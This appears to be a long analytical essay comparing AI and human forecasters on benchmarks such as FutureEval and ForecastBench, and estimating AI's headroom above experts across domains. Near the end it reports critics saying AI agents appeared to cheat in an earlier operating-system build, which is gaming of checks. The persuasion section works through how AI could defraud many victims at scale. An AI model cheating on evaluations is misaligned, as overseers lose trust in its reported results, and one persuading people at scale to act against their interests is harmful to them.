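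The tournament design removes most of the bots' advantage in speed. In the spring tournament, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the Pros had three days for each question and the bots had an hour and a half. Only the last forecast before a question closed counted, so a bot gained nothing over the Pros by answering quickly or updating constantly. The Pros answered 99 questions in about 14 weeks, so they did not spend three full days on each. But they could see and discuss each other's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots.

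The Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions but only narrowly won overall, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The Pros may therefore have been better on a typical question but more prone to large mistakes.

Bots have also risen in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. In 2025 the best bot came eighth out of 549 entrants, according to a TIME article reposted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on August 20, 2026, a bot was leading the summer Cup and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots. Most entrants are amateurs, and with only about 50 or 60 questions, luck strongly affects the order at the top.

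### Good Judgment's objections

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset questions", which a program generates from data such as share prices and interest rates. The other half comes from "market questions", which are taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites and more often concern one-off events.

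In April 2026, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argued that people were still well ahead of AI where it mattered. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gives Brier scores on market questions of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. A forecaster who always gave 80% to the actual outcome would score about the same as the superforecasters, and one who always gave 76% would score about the same as the AI. The AI's error was about 50% larger, but the equivalent probabilities differ by only about four percentage points.

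Good Judgment also objected to headlines based on the wrong leaderboard. New systems first appear, often within about ten days, on a preliminary board that scores only dataset questions. After 50 days they reach the tournament board, which also includes market questions. Four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary board in March, but by mid-April three had fallen back below them as more questions resolved.

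In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems on the tournament leaderboard were now statistically level with superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions, which no identified system had done before. Seventeen submissions were ahead of superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but that is still evidence only about dataset questions. The systems' scores overlap with the superforecasters', which fits a tie better than an AI lead.

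Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters in this comparison were no longer forecasting for it. They had answered their questions in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. Current AI answers different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty to compare the two, and it accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. These problems are good reasons to distrust a precise ranking on ForecastBench, but FutureEval avoids most of them. Its Pros could talk to each other and made new forecasts on the same questions as the bots, and they too ended up almost level with them.

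An AI can also score well by copying a market price, which is a harder objection to answer. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts ForecastBench gave it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August had beaten the price it was given, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest.

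A forecast can be less accurate than the market price and still contain information that the price doesn't reflect. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, looked for such information in 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Frontier models added almost none, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round of human forecasts available. If this holds for newer systems and more human forecasts, people may have better independent judgment than models on market questions, even where both score equally well.

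### What search and other tools add

A forecasting bot is usually a general language model inside a *scaffold*, a program that guides it through the research. Cassi's scaffold breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final answer.

Metaculus once estimated that a good scaffold was worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, according to a July 2026 essay on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Models were gaining about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's forecasting scale, so nine months would be about 8 points. Alexander's rough figures on that scale are 20 for the best AI without a scaffold, 30 for the best with one and 35 for professional forecasters. Scaffolds would therefore close between half and two thirds of the gap between AI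 without a scaffold and the professionals. The advantage may be shrinking, since Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, put it at about six months in November.

The evidence is less clear on which parts of a scaffold matter. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran the older model DeepSeek-R1 with eleven research set-ups, and the scores were too close to show that any search provider was best. Even the version with no research was not clearly worse than the one using a leading news search service. Extra reasoning helped more consistently. In all eight pairs of bots that differed only in reasoning effort, the one that reasoned more did better, and GPT-5.1's average score against the other Metaculus bots rose from 4.6 to 11.3.

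Combining forecasts also helped, up to a point. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pros, while combinations of two to ten bots scored around −2. In the summer, the ten best bots combined scored −0.26, but all 274 combined scored −12.08, because most of the added bots were weaker forecasters.

Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference when everyone uses frontier models. We should expect this even if scaffolds have not improved, because when bots use similar models, the remaining differences between them must come from something else.

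A forecaster mostly needs bandwidth to read hundreds of sources, but needs judgment to decide which ones to believe. One forecast that Alexander bought from the company FutureSearch cited 212 sources, took five minutes and cost $8. Giving professionals and bots the same fixed packet of articles would help separate judgment from bandwidth, but neither FutureEval nor ForecastBench does this.

### The same information for people and models

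Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, came close to that test for business predictions. They compared how well people and models could predict which of 30 technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most. Both saw the same 500-word summaries, without the projects' names or the money raised so far.

Csaszar and colleagues measured how closely each predicted ranking of projects matched the final one, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guessing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The best of three investors with MBA training scored 0.45, and a combined ranking from 346 managers scored 0.19. Given two projects, Gemini picked the more successful one 79% of the time, and the best investor did so 67% of the time.

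More thinking might explain this gap, but better access to information can't. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, writing an analysis for each of the 870 comparisons, while each investor sorted the 30 summaries once. Together, the managers made the same 870 comparisons and still did badly, so making that many comparisons was not enough to do well. But each manager made only three, and 346 people with different standards are unlikely to be as consistent as one model.

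The result is also uncertain, because the difference between Gemini and the best investor just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.063) and compares the best of 19 models with the best of three people. The experiment is decent evidence that models can judge business proposals better than many experienced managers do, but none of the people were trained forecasters, so it does not show how models would compare with superforecasters.

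### Covering more questions

An AI that forecasts as well as an expert can still be much more useful, because it can cover more questions and revisit them more often. Anthony Vassalo of the research organisation RAND told TIME that human forecasters would need months for a first pass through all the questions RAND follows. A bot could do that every day. If a contest scored forecasts for as long as a question stayed open, a bot that updated its forecast within minutes of each new announcement would beat an equally good human who checked once a week.

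That bandwidth can also be worth money. The founder of an AI forecasting company told Alexander that its bot had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. According to Alexander, many people can find a mispriced market, but it takes them hours and they can bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. A bot can bet on hundreds of markets a week. The founder did not expect to repeat the result, because the bot had already taken most of the easy profits. As in trading, such profits are weak evidence of better judgment on any single question.

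### The dispute over the ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting geopolitics, because such people are already near the limit of accuracy. Daniel Reeves makes a similar case from a 2010 study he wrote with Goel and others, which found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. If thousands of people betting money can barely improve on a simple formula, most of the remaining error may be due to chance.

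The percentages refer to root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss. In his August 2026 reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that these percentages understate the markets' advantage. In the sports data, a model that used each team's record beat one that used only which team was at home by 0.8 percentage points. The market beat the team-record model by another 0.4 points, half the gain from using team records. The simple film model already included how many screens each film would open on and how often people were searching for it online, which was most of the obvious information.

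Alexander also argues that sports are built to be unpredictable. Leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, since few people would watch a contest with a known winner. Goel, Reeves and co-authors had anticipated this and looked separately at American football games between a winning team and a losing one. The home-team model did worse on these games, but two betting markets had errors of 13.0 and 13.2 points, compared with 13.5 for the model that used team records. The markets' errors were therefore still only 2% to 4% smaller. However, those games were played under the same salary cap, and they provide little evidence about wars or elections.

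On Metaculus, professional forecasters score about 0.13 Brier points better than someone who always says 50%. In the sports study, the corresponding gain was 0.04. World events are evidently more predictable than football games, but part of the gap in scores comes from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. Anyone can get those right, so they aren't evidence that an AI could beat experts on hard ones.

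More basically, the study is limited as evidence for a ceiling because it compares markets with simple models and not with the best possible forecast. If the markets and models both leave out the same information, their scores will be similar no matter how much that information would have improved the forecasts.

### Testing Alexander's three anchors

Alexander is about 70% confident that AI will far surpass top humans. To estimate how far, he offers three "anchors" on the Metaculus scale, where professionals score about 35 and a perfect forecaster would score 100.

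Under one anchor, AI improves on the best humans by as much as the 2010 markets improved on simple models, which gives a score of 56. Under another, AI beats Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, by as much as Samotsvety beats ordinary professionals, which gives 65. The highest anchor, 85, is based on chess, where Alexander estimates that the best humans are about three pawns short of perfect play.

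He then imagines a prediction market at 50% on an event that does in fact happen, and estimates that AIs with these scores would on average give it 54%, 56% or 62%. Those gains look tiny, but an average hides how far the individual forecasts move. Suppose an AI looks at many markets at 50%, moves half of them to 64% and the other half to 36%, and is right about the probabilities. Among the events that happen, 64% will be ones it put at 64% and the rest will be ones it put at 36%, for an average of about 54%. The same calculation for all three anchors gives:

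| Anchor | Average forecast for events that happen | Individual forecasts that would produce it | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market alone | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 56 | 54% | 64% or 36% | 0.23 |
| 65 | 56% | 67% or 33% | 0.22 |
| 85 | 62% | 75% or 25% | 0.19 |

An AI would be very profitable even at the lowest anchor, since it could pay 50 cents for a contract worth 64 cents. Even at the highest anchor, about three quarters of the error on these questions would remain. An AI's judgment could therefore be far more profitable than the best humans' and still leave most close elections uncertain.

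The anchors are uncertain. Alexander calls some of the arithmetic guesswork, says he relied increasingly on AI for it, and jokes that the essay might be a product of "AI psychosis". The scale is also logarithmic, so equal steps along it don't represent equal improvements in accuracy.

Samotsvety's score matters most, because two of the three estimates depend heavily on it and nobody has measured it well. Alexander gets 65 by assuming the team scores 50, 15 points above the professionals, and adding another 15. But the 50 comes from the team's own track-record page, and a reviewer suggested that 40 would be more realistic. The team would then lead by 5 points, and Alexander's estimate would drop to 45. The chess estimate multiplies the same gap by three, so it would fall from 85 to around 50 or 55.

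Alexander argues that sports are a poor guide to world events, but to get the 56 he takes the size of the improvement from the study of sports and films. If sports results understate the value of good judgment, 56 could be too low. There is also no particular reason for AI to stop after an improvement of that size.

Chess is the weakest of the analogies. Alexander responds to the objection that AI can practise chess millions of times by saying he is asking only how close people come to perfect play. But chess players can see the whole board, whereas even a perfect forecaster may lack information that nobody has or that does not exist yet. The calculation also assumes that the gap between good and excellent humans relates to the remaining headroom in the same way in both fields. And the number of pawns depends on the time allowed, as the handicap matches with Leela showed.

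The anchors help show what different amounts of headroom would mean in practice, but they give little reason to prefer 56 to 45 or 85.

### Mistakes that experts could have avoided

Better judgment could probably have reduced some of the experts' errors. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions about AI with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, before the end of the year, and AI went on to solve one.

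One missed 5% forecast could be bad luck, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest a mistake in judgment. But these questions all depend on the same underlying trend, so they provide fewer independent tests than they seem to. The AI forecasters made the same mistake as the humans, so the errors show that there was room to improve on the experts, but not that current systems could do it.

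Crowds of forecasters are generally well calibrated, meaning that events they put at 70% happen about 70% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that a study of about a million questions found this across 12 subject areas, but with systematic bias in some of the most consequential ones. A well-calibrated crowd can still have room to improve. If incumbents win half of all elections, a forecaster who gives every incumbent a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones will win.

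AI also seems weaker at predicting the effects of policy, which requires conditional forecasts, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. The Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander in November thought AI was still behind top superforecasters at this.

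The institute is studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it forward many times, which nobody can do with a real election. If a war breaks out in 70 of 100 replays, they know its probability was about 70%. They can then measure how much of a forecaster's error came from chance and how much from judgment.

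## Which domains should be expected to have large headroom above humans?

Mathematics and the search for software flaws are good candidates for large headroom above the best experts, because a system can check many of its own attempts and chance plays little part. Long-term investing is a weaker candidate, because chance hides most differences in skill and competitors copy good ideas. Drug development and running a company may leave plenty of room for better choices, but patients, customers and regulators set much of the pace. Nobody has measured the ceiling in any of these fields, so a forecaster has to work out what holds human experts back in each and whether a machine would face the same limit.

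### Why most work may be unlike chess

The best-known argument for expecting little headroom comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity: a technology that can transform society, but over decades and under human control. Their case about headroom has four steps:

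1. People have important limits, notably speed. This is why machines far outperform them at chess, where a person working with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves.
2. Most work does not require fast reactions or high-speed calculation. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part while people stay in charge of the whole system.
3. There are therefore relatively few real-world mental tasks at which AI could beat people by as much as it does at chess.
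4. In many other areas, the outcome is partly random and people are already close to the irreducible error. The essay's two examples are forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, so a program that beat an average person would not refute their claim. They also say they are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasters or limited patience in persuaders.

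In slides based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into computational limits, as in chess, intrinsic limits, as in writing, and knowledge limits, as in medical research. The slides don't define these terms, but the examples suggest what they mean. A chess player faces a computational limit because working through more variations would reveal better moves. Writing may have an intrinsic limit because, past some point, a news report can't get much better. Medical researchers face a knowledge limit because nobody knows whether a new drug is safe until someone tests it.

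More computing power can overcome a computational limit but not an intrinsic one. It can help with a knowledge limit only by making experiments quicker or helping researchers choose better ones. If most tasks aren't like chess, as Narayanan argues, AI's big lead over humans at chess is weak evidence of how far it could surpass them at most other tasks.

### Two meanings of speed

Narayanan and Kapoor count both fast reactions and fast calculation as speed. Fast reactions help when an opportunity is about to disappear, while fast calculation helps whenever working through more possibilities leads to a better choice, even if the deadline is a year away.

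Slow chess requires no quick reactions, so speed can explain the machines' lead there only if it includes calculation. But if speed includes calculation, it is much less obvious that most work doesn't need it. A mathematician with ten years to solve a problem would still benefit from trying more approaches, and so would an engineer choosing among a million possible designs. The argument uses the broad meaning of speed to explain chess, but it is most convincing about other work when speed means only quick reactions.

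Even in chess, calculation is only part of the explanation, as the searchless network and the improvements to Stockfish showed.

*We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, an essay from February 2025, suggests that machines will pull furthest ahead at tasks human brains are badly suited to. A cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. Human brains are badly suited to multiplication, even though it isn't hard in itself. Chess programs have a smaller advantage, since they can't fit a champion's lifetime of work into one second. The essay attributes this to the fact that chess partly depends on recognising complicated patterns, which people do fairly well.

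On this view, machines have the most headroom where human brains are least suited to the work, whether or not the work is urgent. The essay also suggests that AI caught up on tests such as the bar exam because it could run through thousands of reasoning steps and had memorised a huge number of facts, though its judgment was not clearly better. If so, engineers can sometimes turn a task that seems to need wisdom into one that needs a lot of computing.

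*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, gives two examples of large AI leads that did not come from quick reactions, since neither task is urgent. In predicting the shapes of proteins, accuracy had stalled at around 40% before DeepMind's program AlphaFold reached about 90%. In theorem proving, AI has solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for years.

The protein example is better evidence than it first appears. The 40% came mostly from programs that scientists had written, so it measured experts with software, which is roughly the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. These experts were far from the limit, although many of them may have thought the remaining error was irreducible. The original argument helps predict which tasks computers will lead in only if some of their leads don't count as speed. A defender could attribute AlphaFold's lead to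 speed because it does an enormous amount of arithmetic, but the same reasoning would apply to any lead a computer could have.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true almost by construction, because every improvement in AI also improves what a person using it can do. A forecaster can avoid this problem by checking whether adding a person improves the machine's results. In chess it no longer does, so the fact that a human with a chess program plays as well as the program is not evidence of the human's skill.

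### Are people already near the limit?

Replying to the irreducible-error argument in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and his co-authors agree that some error is irreducible but see no reason for the limit to be at the level of the best humans. The most skilled person in a village of 100 will usually be worse than the most skilled in a city of a million, who will be worse than the best in the world. Human evolution did not select for good scores in forecasting tournaments, so it would be a coincidence if the best living forecasters were about as good as possible.

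They add that any past attempt to identify the ceiling would have put it too low. In 1980 the obvious candidates were professional pundits, in 2010 individual superforecasters, and in 2020 teams of superforecasters. People with better methods or tools later surpassed each group.

This history shows that observers are bad at recognising ceilings, but it doesn't show how much room is left. Improvements can shrink as a field approaches a limit, and Alexander and his co-authors accept that forecasting is one of the more plausible places to find one. Top performers often finish close together, but that doesn't show how much room is left either. The best human chess players are within about a hundred rating points of one another, near the limit of what human brains can do at chess. Stockfish is hundreds of points above them all, so the limit of the game is well above the human one.

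Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not *meaningfully outperform* trained people at forecasting. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes this prediction as already being falsified, and cites an estimate that AI would match superforecasters by mid-2027. AI seems to have matched them about a year earlier than that, but matching them doesn't contradict the prediction.

The evidence on persuasion is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerns people acting against their own interests, which few experiments have tested. They discuss a study of dangerous capabilities in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. Others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, but people often donate anyway. An AI that succeeds at either task might still be unable to persuade someone to hand over their savings.

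In reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a controlled 2025 study in which GPT-4, when it had personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the study does not test the prediction either. The reply also mentions suicides and an attempted assassination that people have linked to chatbot conversations. The harm in these cases was extremely serious, but there is no comparison with what a human could have persuaded the same person to do, and it is hard to know how much the conversations contributed.

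A persuader can also gain a lot from execution bandwidth. Suppose a skilled fraudster speaks to 20 people a day and convinces 2% of them, or one person every two or three days. An AI that convinces only 1% but holds 20,000 conversations a day would find 200 victims a day, making it a far greater threat despite being less persuasive. A human's limited patience is a minor weakness in a single conversation, but it matters much more when the alternative is thousands of AI copies that never tire.

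### Work with no clear test of success

By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were putting more weight on a different distinction, between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and accept that it has made rapid progress on the first kind of task, but they see a "growing chasm" between the two. They also expect human and organisational change to determine the pace of AI's effects on society.

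Their evidence comes partly from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which gave agents the central questions of two good unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers and rejected both.

Two case studies can show that a gap exists, but not that it is growing. The graders may also have been strict because they had their own answers to compare with the agents'. And the boundary isn't very clear. Designing machine-learning experiments seems open-ended, yet the best model beat the experts on TasteVal, where each experiment ended in a measurable score. Perhaps the model's judgment was good enough there because it had a score for each attempt.

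This newer distinction fits the evidence better than the one based on speed. Mathematics is slow work, but a computer can check a proof, and AI has made some of its most impressive advances there. However, being easy to verify mostly affects how soon AI can reach or pass the experts, and doesn't determine how much headroom there is. There might be a far better way to run a school than anyone has tried, but developers would struggle to train an AI to find it because the results take years to appear and depend on many other things.

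### Five questions for a forecaster

For any task, a forecaster can get a rough idea of the likely headroom, and how much it would be worth, by asking:

1. Does the clock decide the outcome?
2. Can someone check attempts cheaply?
3. How much of the outcome is random?
4. Will rivals copy the advantage?
5. Which steps outside the machine's control can't be hurried?

One way to test whether speed is decisive in a domain is to ask how useful an expert's correct answer would be if it came a week late. If it would be useless, a machine can win on speed alone, and its lead may be little evidence of better judgment. If it would be just as useful, any lasting lead must come from better choices or from doing more work.

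When results are easy to check, repeated attempts are useful and developers can train models against the checks. But the easily checked part of a job may not be the important part. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but a lawyer's more valuable work, such as preparing a legal filing, has no single correct answer. A forecaster should ask whether the check covers the whole job or only the part that resembles an exam.

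One way to estimate how much of an outcome is due to chance is to see how often similar choices in similar circumstances lead to different results. It is safer to treat this estimate as an upper limit, because a better decision-maker might notice differences that experts miss.

When the reward depends on being ahead of others, as in trading, better judgment may bring little lasting profit because competitors copy it, but a cure works just as well after every hospital has learned about it.

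### What faster thinking can't speed up

Amdahl's law shows how much a job speeds up when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and AI can do 70 hours of that work 50 times faster. Those 70 hours shrink to 1.4 and the other 30 stay the same, so the whole job takes 31.4 hours, which is only about 3.2 times faster.

In general, if a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. In this example, *f* is 0.7, so even an infinitely fast AI could not make the job more than 3.3 times faster.

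The law assumes that the slow steps stay the same, but better judgment can make some of them unnecessary. Suppose the remaining 30 hours consist of ten three-hour laboratory tests. Making the AI ten times faster again would save only about an hour and a quarter. If it instead chose tests well enough to need only five, the job would take 16.4 hours, 6.1 times faster than at the start. So once the thinking is fast, better judgment may save more time than extra speed.

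A central disagreement is over how far judgment can reduce the need for outside steps. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, which learned chess in a few hours by playing itself, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades because developers had to test each improvement safely on real roads. AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice. If future AI could learn from as little experience as people do, developers would need to do far less testing.

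The comparison is somewhat unfair because teenagers begin with years of experience moving around in the world. It does show that self-driving cars took so long partly because the machines learned slowly, not only because of a fixed property of roads. A company would still have to show that a car that had learned quickly was safe, and measuring how often rare accidents happen takes a lot of driving.

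Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. They also think some of these limits should exist. A society might refuse to let a machine experiment on patients or economic policy as fast as it could propose experiments.

These limits don't apply equally to everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan note in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. For example, a criminal can use AI to break into a hospital's computers without waiting for the approvals the hospital may need before using AI to defend them.

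### Eight domains compared

The table applies the five questions to eight kinds of work. A dagger (†) marks an inference. The other entries rest on evidence or arguments from sources discussed in this section and earlier ones.

| Domain | Does the clock decide? | Are attempts cheap to check? | How much is chance? | Do rivals erode the advantage? | What can't be hurried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
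| Fast trading | Yes | Yes, within seconds | A little | Only by becoming faster | Almost nothing† |
| Long-term investing | No | No, it takes years | A lot | Yes | Waiting for prices to move† |
| Finding software flaws | Sometimes† | Often, with a working attack | A little† | Yes, by finding the same flaws | Human confirmation |
| Repairing software flaws | Sometimes† | Partly, as tests can miss side effects† | A little† | No† | Review and installation |
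| Mathematics | No | Yes, if the proof is in Lean | Almost none† | No | Choosing what is worth proving† |
| Drug trials | No† | No, because the trial is the check† | A fair amount† | Slowly, because of patents† | Safety checks and patients' responses |
| Persuasion | Sometimes† | Opinions are, costly actions aren't† | Unknown | Yes, if people become wary† | Building trust† |
| Running a company | Rarely† | No† | A lot† | Yes† | Staff, customers and regulators† |

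Mathematics is the strongest candidate for large headroom. AI has already gone beyond what mathematicians had managed on several famous problems. In November 2026 it was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, and Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that the news had alarmed many people in the AI industry. The headroom has no obvious reason to end here, although the easier problems may run out, leaving ones that need much more computing.

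Finding software flaws looks similar, except that a well-checked program may have few left to find. Repairing them depends more on people, as the backlog of unfixed flaws shows.

Fast trading has little headroom left. Long-term investing may have more, but anyone who found it would have trouble proving it.

In drug trials, the room for improvement lies mainly in choosing what to test. If one candidate drug in ten passes its trials and better judgment raises that to one in five, the same number of trials will produce twice as many drugs, even if each trial takes as long as before. Kapoor and colleagues argue that forecasters too often stop once they have identified trials as the bottleneck, without asking whether other forms of testing or different regulation could make trials faster. A forecast for medicine therefore has to include a forecast of what regulators will do.

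Headroom is hardest to estimate for running a company. A chief executive makes few big decisions, each under different conditions, and luck affects them all. An AI might make far better decisions than any living executive, but it could take shareholders ten years to find out. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Anthropic's newest model close to the level of most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, though still well behind them in important parts of many tasks. But this standard excludes dealing with other people, which is much of an executive's job.

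### Can slow progress cause a sudden jump?

Once an AI is good enough to do a job, its owner can run thousands of copies, each working faster than a person, as soon as enough chips are available. A small improvement in judgment could therefore lead to a large increase in output if it meant that people trusted the system to work alone instead of having to supervise it.

Suppose a task takes an employee eight hours. AI can attempt it almost instantly, but a person needs two hours to check the attempt and must do the whole task if the attempt fails. The average human time is 2 + 8 × (1 − *p*) hours, where *p* is the AI's chance of success.

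| AI's success rate | Attempts checked | Human hours per task | Output per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | All | 8.0 | Same as before |
| 60% | All | 5.2 | 1.5 times |
| 90% | All | 2.8 | 2.9 times |
| 99% | All | 2.08 | 3.8 times |
| 99% | One in 20 | 0.18 | 44 times |

If people check every attempt, raising the success rate from 25% to 99% increases output less than fourfold. When they check only one attempt in 20, output rises more than elevenfold with no further improvement in the AI. The last row assumes that people eventually discover and redo every failure, including those in attempts they didn't check. A company would be much slower to cut back on checking if an undiscovered failure could kill someone or cost millions.

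Success rates on long tasks can also jump, because one mistake may ruin all the work. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of completing 20 steps without an error. That chance rises to 36% if it gets each step right 95% of the time, and to 82% at 99%. Steady progress on individual steps can look like a sudden breakthrough to someone who only sees whether the whole task succeeds.

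AI Futures Project makes a more general version of this argument about AI that improves AI research. It does not expect a single discontinuity, but points out that a smooth curve can still become extremely steep. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes self-improvement seriously but argues that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. The two views are partly compatible, because an AI company could adopt a better research agent within days while most employers took years to reorganise around it. Factories that switched to electricity made big gains only after their owners had redesigned the buildings and production lines, and the effect took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures.

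Current systems still need a lot of checking. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday work tasks with short instructions and realistically messy files. Even with leading models, agents failed to fully complete four in ten tasks on average. In the example above, a 60% success rate would raise output per human hour by only about half. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents could finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

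AI agents already need very little human help with some tasks. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. A person had to step in once, because the agent lost track of where some login details were stored. The researchers warned app stores to prepare for spam. A spammer can submit a thousand apps without checking any of them, so output may jump earlier for people who don't mind failures.

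Computing costs can also limit the jump. Udinmwen reported that some researchers were using up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. At that rate, 250 working days would cost about $5.8 million, which only very valuable work could justify. Chips running one job can't be used for another, so a company can't have thousands of extra copies for every task at once.

The quoted price of a large AI job can leave out some of its costs. Google said in May 2026 that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, using 2.6 billion tokens at a cost of $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors replied that the prompt was thousands of lines long, that agents had appeared to cheat in an earlier run, and that nobody outside Google could inspect the code. Simple operating systems are common student projects, with many public examples to copy. The quoted price excluded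 earlier runs and the human time spent preparing the prompt, and a buyer would also have to pay someone to check whether the system worked well.

### Two opposite mistakes

A lead in speed is not evidence of better judgment. A trading firm whose programs are nearly always first to act on a stale price may have no unusual insight into which companies will do well over the next ten years. Its advantage disappears when the holding period is longer than a few seconds, so its trading record is a poor reason to let it manage pensions. Similarly, an agent that finishes early tasks faster than experts has not shown that it can run a project lasting months.

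This mistake can also make forecasts too high. When an AI's lead comes from reaction speed, extrapolating the trend may predict gains that don't exist, so a forecaster should look for a handicap test first.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a lead because it comes from speed. In 1996, the chess master David Levy predicted that Kasparov would beat Deep Blue by six games to none. Kasparov won 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, people responded by deciding that chess had always been just brute force. That explanation, even if correct, would not change the fact that Kasparov lost.

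Speed and scale can also change which jobs are worth doing. A company may never have paid an expert to read every line of its old software, because the work would have taken years and probably found little. Thousands of copies of an AI with ordinary judgment could do it in a weekend. An attacker could run the same search, and might break into the network before anyone at the company had read the first report from its own search.
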